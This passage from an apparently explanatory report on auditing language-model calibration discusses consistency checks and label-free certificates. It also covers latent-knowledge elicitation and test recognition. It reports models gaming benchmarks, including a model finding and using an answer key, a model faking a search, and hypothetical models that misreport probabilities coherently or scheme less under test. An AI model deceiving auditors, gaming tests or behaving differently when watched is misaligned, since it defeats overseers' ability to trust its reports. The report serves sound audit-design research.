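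They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about future events, using 380 questions and their variants. One check compared the answers to a question and its negation, and another compared the answers to different wordings of a question. A third looked for impossible trends, such as a fall in the total number of people who have ever climbed Everest. The last tested whether the answers followed Bayes' rule, which requires that P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A). The table shows how often violations exceeded 0.2 on the researchers' scale.

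| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to answer the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Different wordings | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Impossible trends | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The rows are not directly comparable. A violation of 0.2 means a gap of 20 percentage points in the negation check but only 4 in the Bayes check, because the researchers took a square root in the Bayes check. The last column matters more for an auditor. Asking GPT-4 to answer both versions of each question nearly eliminated its large negation errors but did not improve its results on the other checks. A model can therefore learn to satisfy one check without acquiring more coherent beliefs.

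In 2024, Paleka and colleagues extended the approach to ten checks and newer models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, still violated the negation rule on 58% of question pairs from prediction sites and 52% of pairs based on news articles. Violations of some checks correlated with poor Brier scores, but the correlation varied widely between checks.

| Measure | Correlation on prediction-site questions | Correlation on news questions |
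|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a general-knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The first three rows measure incoherence by the trader's profit. The conditional check, which requires the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of both, correlated closely with accuracy. The combined score correlated with accuracy only slightly better than an ordinary exam did. Some of the correlation is probably because stronger models are both more coherent and more accurate. The researchers tested few models and left out those with a Brier score worse than 0.25.

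They also tried to make GPT-4o-mini more coherent by generating related questions and adjusting its answers to remove the trader's profit. This reduced violations on the checks they targeted, but it did not reliably improve the Brier score or the results on other checks. Coherence can therefore help an auditor compare models that haven't been trained for it. Once developers train for coherence, or a model has a reason to appear coherent, the correlation between coherence and the Brier score may disappear.

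Recent systems still give inconsistent probabilities. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) cites a 2026 audit by Li and colleagues of Jev, the commercial decision model that also took part in ProbabilityBench. The sum of Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" differed from 100% by 6.4 points on average, about five times the variation between repeated calls. When Li and colleagues asked about three mutually exclusive labels one at a time, the probabilities added up to 114% on average.

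### From incoherence to calibration error

Kato calculates what such contradictions imply about calibration when nobody knows the outcomes. An incoherent model can still be calibrated. Suppose an auditor shows a model many reviews, half of them positive, and asks for the probability that each is positive and, separately, the probability that it is not. The model answers the first question with 0% or 100% and is always right, and it answers the second with 50% every time. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, yet every pair adds up to 50% or 150% instead of 100%. The number or size of the contradictions therefore doesn't measure calibration error.

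Averages are more informative. If a model is calibrated on a question, its average answer equals the frequency of the event, and frequencies always obey the laws of probability. Suppose a model's average answers are 70% for an event and 45% for its negation. If the event really happens with frequency $r$, the calibration errors on the two questions add up to at least

$$|0.70-r|+|0.45-(1-r)|\ \ge\ 0.15 .$$

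The average error over the two questions is therefore at least 7.5 points, whatever the outcomes. Kato calls such a lower bound a label-free certificate (a "label" in machine learning is a known answer). It can show only that a model is at least this badly calibrated, and it can't show which answer is wrong. If the event happens 70% of the time, all the error is in the second answer, and if it happens 55% of the time, all the error is in the first.

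The auditor can sometimes prove more by grouping the answers. Suppose that on half of the items the model says 80% for the event and 35% for the negation, and on the other half it says 40% and 45%. The averages, 60% and 40%, are coherent, but the two answers add up to 115% in the first group and 85% in the second, so the average error is again at least 7.5 points. The trader sells both tickets in the first group and buys both in the second. For such bets to prove ordinary miscalibration, the stake on each question may depend only on the model's answer to that question. Kato proves that, when answers can take only finitely many values, the best bets of this kind give the largest lower bound on miscalibration that the answers and their logical relations allow.

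The largest bound can be unstable. Suppose a model answers a question and its negation with 0% and 49.9% on half of the items, and with 100% and 50.1% on the rest. The average error must be more than 25 points. If someone rounds 49.9% and 50.1% to 50%, the bound falls to zero, because the auditor can no longer use the second answer to tell the two groups apart. Kato therefore also offers a stable version, in which stakes may change only gradually with the stated probability, but it gives smaller bounds. With the setting Kato used for one of two data sets, it would certify an error of only 0.05 points in this example.

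Kato then tested four systems on two public data sets, one of news articles and one of encyclopedia entries. Each system had to say, in several ways, which category an item belonged to. Kato fixed the method and registered the analysis before collecting the main data. One system failed a preset condition for continuing on one data set, which left seven tests. All seven produced a positive certificate, from 2.9 points for Jev to 19.4 points for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. The tests needed between 170 and 1,580 items to first detect an error. The certificates captured between about half and nine tenths of the actual errors, which Kato estimated using the known labels.

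These results depend on several assumptions:

- The items are independent draws from the same source.
- The auditor chooses each stake before seeing the answers it applies to.
- The logical relations are right. If the auditor leaves out a possible category, a perfectly calibrated model can receive a positive certificate.
- The answers go into the calculation exactly as the system gives them, without rounding.

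The certificate covers a weighted average over a fixed set of questions, so it says nothing definite about any one of them.

### A coherent false answer

None of these checks can detect misreported probabilities that are consistent with each other. Suppose a model believes that an event has a 70% chance and its negation 30%, but states 20% and 80%. The stated probabilities add up to 100%, a trader can make no sure profit, and the certificate is zero. If the model's belief is accurate, both answers are 50 points off, and its expected Brier score is 0.46 instead of 0.21. Nobody can compute that score without outcomes. Kato therefore reads a certificate of zero as "not refuted" and never as evidence of calibration.

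Asking related questions can expose a model that lies carelessly. Suppose a model believes that two independent events each have a 70% chance of happening, and that both have a 49% chance, but it subtracts each probability from 100% before reporting it. It reports 30% for each event and 51% for both, which is impossible because both events can't be more likely than either one alone. But if the model reports 20% for each event and 4% for both, it passes. Any set of answers computed from a single probability distribution is coherent, whether or not the model believes that distribution.

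Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests could help detect lies, because they assume it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. This is plausible for a model that has to invent each answer separately, especially if the auditor asks in fresh sessions where the model can't remember its earlier answers, but less plausible for one that can use the same false premise in every session. Their experiments did not test the assumption on models that had a reason to lie. Fluri and colleagues also warn that finding no contradictions doesn't mean there are no faults.

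### Eliciting latent knowledge

Coherence is easiest to fake if the model can repeat a ready-made story, such as whatever its judge already believes. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described this as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and has learned to predict what the cameras will show. Thieves may take the diamond and tamper with a camera so that the screen still shows it. The system's predictions may depend on information about the theft, but a person watching the screen sees nothing wrong.

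The developers want to train a "reporter", a component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the system's internal state. They train it on cases in which people are confident of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do equally well. One states what the system knows, and the other predicts what a person watching the screen would conclude and gives that answer. Their answers differ only when the judge is mistaken, so no training score or calibration test on cases the judge can check can distinguish them.

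Linked questions don't solve the problem, because a mistaken judge can have coherent beliefs. Suppose the system's internal state implies a 3% chance that the diamond is in the vault and a 96% chance that it is gone and somebody has tampered with the camera. A judge watching the screen would say 98% and 1%. Each pair of answers is consistent with the laws of probability. If the auditor also asks whether the alarm went off or the door opened, a system that reports what the judge would believe can give the answers the judge would expect.

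A second model may not help either. If its developers trained it on the same kind of human judgements, it may also have learned to give the answer the judge would reach, in which case the two models will agree. If only the second model reports the theft, the auditor learns that at least one of them is wrong, but can't tell which without going into the vault.

Christiano and colleagues considered favouring the reporter that needs less computation, since simulating a person's reasoning seems like extra computation when the system already contains the answer. But if the system's concepts are very different from ours, translating that answer into human terms could take more computation than predicting what a person would say.

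Researchers have also looked for coherence inside models instead of in their answers. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues trained a simple probe on a model's internal activity to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 100%, while avoiding answers near 50%. A probe that reverses every probability meets both requirements equally well, so the method needs some other way to decide which end of the scale means "true". A probe that detects what most people believe would also meet both requirements.

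## Misreporting only where the test does not reach

A model that misreports on only a few tasks gives the auditor fewer chances to notice than one that misreports on every task, and it can hide the false reports among honest ones. A calibration score averaged over thousands of patches therefore gives the engineer very little evidence about the one patch that could lock out every customer.

### What a clean sample rules out

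Suppose the auditor can check whether a report is false, for example because they built the questions and know the true probabilities. They check 3,000 reports at random and find none that are false. If a fraction $r$ of all reports were false, the chance of this result would be $(1-r)^{3000}$, which falls to 5% when $r$ is about 0.1%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one report in 1,000 is false.

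A fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases would probably escape the same audit, because

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{3000}\approx 0.74 .$$

The auditor would miss the misreporting 74% of the time. A model that answers a million questions a year would make about 100 such false reports. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor would need about 30,000 checks.

With real events, the auditor usually sees only whether each event happened, which makes rare misreports harder still to find. Suppose a model reports a 1% chance of failure on 10,000 tasks. The report is true for all but 20 of them, where the real chance is 30%. If every report were true, the auditor would expect 100 failures, with a standard deviation of about 10. The 20 hidden cases add

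$$20\times(0.30-0.01)=5.8$$

failures, well within the usual variation. A test that fails an honest forecaster at most 5% of the time would catch this model about 13% of the time. By the sample-size formula from the basic audit, the auditor would need about 235,000 reports with the same share of hidden cases to have an 80% chance of catching it.

A proper score doesn't help much, because the 20 false reports raise the expected Brier score by only 0.00017. A small tolerance for calibration error can also hide much more misreporting. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers made models artificially uncertain about chosen groups, such as husbands with more than 13 years of education. It suggests that an auditor might accept a calibration error of 1 to 3 percentage points, since real models are never perfectly calibrated. A tolerance of 1 point would allow a 50-point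 misreport on one case in fifty.

### When a test looks like a test

These calculations assume that the model treats test cases and real cases alike. If it can tell them apart, more test questions won't fix the problem, because none of them shows what the model does in real use.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the gap as

$$\text{ED}=P_T-P_D,$$

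where $P_T$ is the average of some measure of behaviour in test-like settings and $P_D$ is its average in real use. They prove that a score averaged over both settings cannot reveal the gap. One model might behave well in every test and never in real use, while another behaves well half the time in both. In an equal mix of the two settings, both models score 50%. The same applies to calibration. If events given 70% happen 70% of the time in tests and 60% in real use, the pooled record looks like that of a model that is 5 points off everywhere.

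The paper reports no new experiments, but it collects evidence that current models recognise tests. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was taking a web-research benchmark, found the answer key and used it. Anthropic also found signs of test recognition in models' internal activity in 26% of problems from a software benchmark, 16% of a test for destructive coding and less than 1% of real conversations. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that such signs show that a model represents something about its situation, not that it behaves differently as a result.

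*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open-weight models. In one, the models read chat transcripts and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. Twenty-four did better than chance. The best scored 71% on a scale where chance is 50%, while people scored 82% in an earlier study. Much of this ability was recognising the format of exam questions. When the researchers varied format and purpose separately, the best score fell to 62%, and some models that had done well fell to about 50%.

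The researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, then reworded the prompts in ways that made some models' own judgements much worse. The classifier still scored at least 98%, so a model that fails to identify a test when asked may still have the information internally. Across the experiments, only one of 15 correlations between different measures of test awareness was significant, so an auditor can't substitute one measure for another. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also found an internal distinction between test and real prompts in all six models it examined.

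Nayan and colleagues then measured how models responded to harmful requests with different introductions. Across 35 models, average compliance fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. The wording clearly affected compliance, but these averages don't fit a simple pattern in which models behave well only when they think someone is testing them.

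### Making audits more realistic

The UK AI Security Institute tried to build tests that models could not recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), four models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company, where they had opportunities to sabotage safety research. The researchers found no sabotage. They also showed three of the models, all versions of Claude, pairs of transcripts and asked which transcript in each pair came from a test. On ordinary coding tasks, the models could barely tell the simulation from the institute's own use of a coding agent; even the best was right only 62% of the time. They recognised the sabotage scenarios much more reliably, often because the situations were unusually sensitive.

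Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by the task itself. Better simulation can reduce the first kind. The second may be unavoidable, but it matters less if the same tasks also occur in real use, since the model would be equally suspicious there.

Models also mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning. The number of such remarks is at best a lower bound on how often models recognize a test.

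*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses extra computing power to make simulated audits more realistic. For each step, a simulator drafts four versions and revises each twice, using criticism from another copy of the model under test. It continues with the version that the copy rates most realistic. Afterwards, the model compares the whole audit with a real conversation. A model that couldn't tell them apart would rate the audit as more realistic half the time.

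| Model | Standard audit rated more realistic | Refined audit rated more realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The refined audits are better but still easy to recognise. Some of the remaining gap comes from the tasks, so the researchers recreated 50 real coding sessions, starting each from the user's first message. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 still picked the real transcript over the simulated one more than 80% of the time, whichever single method was used. This is less encouraging than the institute's near-chance result on ordinary tasks, perhaps because the models are newer, though the simulations also differ. Ahlqvist and colleagues call measuring test awareness an unsolved problem. Their method also gives a copy of the audited model some influence over the audit, although they saw no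 sign of collusion.

### Does recognising a test change the stated confidence?

No published study appears to have measured whether a model states different probabilities because it recognises a test. Experiments on harmful requests or sabotage can't settle this, because a model might refuse more often under test and still report its confidence the same way. Nayan and colleagues do report that telling models they were being tested worsened some models' calibration, but that was the calibration of the models' judgements about whether a prompt was a test.

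The closest experiment is small. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave mathematics problems to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. They either told it that someone would review its reasoning and that it should show its steps ("watched"), or asked for only a brief final answer ("unwatched"). With 24 runs per instruction, the model made two confident errors when watched and four when unwatched, at both of the reasoning settings they tried. A difference this small could easily be chance. The instructions also asked for different kinds of answer, and the researchers counted cautious wording instead of collecting probabilities.

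Related experiments give tentative, mixed evidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that short remarks expressing criticism, approval or something irrelevant raised a model's stated confidence and weakened the link between that confidence and the model's internal probabilities. Arghal and colleagues changed stated confidence by putting the same questions inside a game with a payoff. But *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) found that telling models someone was monitoring their reasoning hardly changed how often they disclosed that a hint had been present. They disclosed it in 21.8% of trials when told about monitoring and 20.7% when not, a difference that could be due to chance.

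An auditor could test the effect by asking the same questions in a test-like setting and an ordinary one, in fresh sessions, and comparing the stated probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that changing a prompt usually changes the answer too, so the auditor should hold the answer fixed and ask the model to rate it in both settings. If the differences between paired ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, about 440 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 2 points. The auditor can detect a shift without knowing the outcomes, but needs them to tell which setting produces better-calibrated reports.

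Telling the model that it is in real use is a poor substitute for an ordinary setting. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to produce a visible marker when it recognizes a test without saying so. Telling it that the situation was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, but telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect. The researchers suggest this is because developers can also evaluate a model after deploying it.

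### Sampling from real use

The auditor can avoid most signs of a test by using real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. They replaced an older model's reply with one written by a new model, and used the results to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release. GPT-5.2 labelled between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that it labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests.

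The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, but some were much worse. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had run a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which better engineering could reduce.

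A more basic limit is that sampling can miss rare faults. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has about a 90% chance of containing no example. The main study also excluded business customers, programmers' direct access to the models and conversations with attached files. These may include some of the most consequential uses.

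None of the predictions were about calibration. An auditor who wants to measure calibration this way needs conversations in which the model states a probability and somebody later establishes what happened. For questions without outcomes, the auditor has only the consistency checks from the previous section.

Outside auditors also rarely have access to private conversations. When Williams and colleagues substituted WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In a separate analysis, OpenAI found that 95% of predictions from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That accuracy is enough to separate common faults from rare ones, but not to certify a small calibration error.

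### Scoring reports later

An auditor can also save the probabilities that a model states in ordinary use and score them once the outcomes are known. The developer can disclose this practice without announcing which reports will be scored. The model then has no separate set of test questions to recognise. Williams and colleagues did something similar for misbehaviour, freezing their predictions for GPT-5.4 before examining the results from real use.

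The drawback is that people rely on the reports before the auditor scores them. The outcomes may also be a biased sample. If the engineer applies only patches with a stated chance of success above 80%, nobody learns whether the others would have worked. The auditor can reduce this bias by running a random share of the rejected patches in an isolated copy of the system, though many decisions outside software can't be tested this way. If the model sees the outcomes, it can also use them to adjust later reports, which the audit of a frozen copy was meant to prevent.

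### Checking more where mistakes cost more

The auditor can sample some groups of cases more heavily than others. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 cases overall, but only in the 5% with the highest stakes, where it occurs once in 500. If the auditor spends 1,500 of the 3,000 checks on that group, the chance of missing the fault falls from 74% to about 5%. To estimate the overall fault rate, the auditor weights the results from each group by its share of all cases. Williams and colleagues propose this kind of sampling for rare failures.

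The gain depends on choosing the right group. If the fault occurs only in the other 95% of tasks, an auditor using the same plan misses it 85% of the time and would have done better with a simple random sample. And if the records contain none of the dangerous situations, the auditor cannot find them by changing the weights.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) proposes sorting a model's answers into groups by its stated confidence, then checking a representative sample from each group. The method doesn't assume that the stated numbers are right. On one set of questions with images, all eight models tested were overconfident, and even the best calibrated, Claude Sonnet 5, was overconfident by 10.1 points. But sorting by confidence wouldn't separate the 20 hidden cases in the earlier example, because the model gives them the same 1% as everything else.

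### Testing subgroups

An auditor who could pick out those 20 cases could easily detect the misreporting. Two or more failures among the 20 would occur less than 2% of the time if the reports were true, but 99% of the time if the real chance of failure were 30%. The table compares this test with coarser ones, each of which an honest forecaster would fail at most 5% of the time.

| What the auditor tests | Expected failures if reports are true | Expected failures with the 20 misreports | Chance of detection |
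|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 reports together | 100 | 105.8 | 13% |
| Twenty categories of 500, with all 20 misreports in one | 5 in that category | 10.8 in that category | 28% |
| Exactly the 20 misreported cases | 0.2 | 6 | 99% |

The auditor can test many groups and still detect misreporting, as long as one group closely matches the misreported cases. With 1,000 candidate groups of 20, the auditor would need to require four failures instead of two to keep false alarms below 5%, and would still catch the right group 89% of the time. Testing all possible groups would not work, because some would look bad by chance in any record. If the auditor chooses groups after seeing the outcomes, they should confirm any suspicious one on new data.

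Even ordinary models can be miscalibrated on some kinds of questions and not others, which is a good reason to test subgroups separately. In *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), a model called Flash stated nearly 100% confidence on all twelve factual questions in a set and got four wrong, although its confidence tracked its accuracy on another task. If a company sent only answers with confidence below 80% to a human reviewer, those errors would never be reviewed. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) uses a learned map of the inputs to find miscalibrated regions without choosing categories beforehand, and confirms them on separate test data. It found that answers with similar stated confidence can have quite different errors depending on the input. Neither result involves a strategic model, so a badly calibrated subgroup is not by itself evidence of dishonesty.

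### Limiting the claim to what the auditor tested

An auditor who can't test the cases that matter can at least avoid making claims about them. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a procedure called TRACE, which narrows a safety claim to what the evidence supports. A claim that a model can do something under the tested conditions usually still holds, but a claim about how often it does so in real use becomes weaker if the model's behaviour depends on the setting.

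A claim that a rate stays below a limit may fail. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer claims a rate below 10% in real use. If other evidence suggests that tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the real rate is about 25%. Nobody has the measurements needed to make such a correction for stated probabilities. TRACE calls a claim "undetermined" when the auditor can't estimate the gap between tests and real use, and most claims that a calibration score carries over from tests to real use would currently be undetermined.

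The auditor also has to record the test conditions, including the model version, prompts, tools, dates and excluded cases, precisely enough for someone to repeat the audit. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) limits its conclusions to the recorded model versions and dates, because a developer's updates may change the answers and their calibration. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 included detailed calibration curves, and calls for every benchmark to report calibration alongside accuracy. Auditors would then have more results to compare, but each result would apply only to its benchmark's conditions.

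Limiting the claim to the tested conditions makes it more accurate, but it doesn't make the model any safer outside them. If the audit covered only routine patches and the engineer's patch changes how every customer logs in, she still needs another way to check it before applying it.
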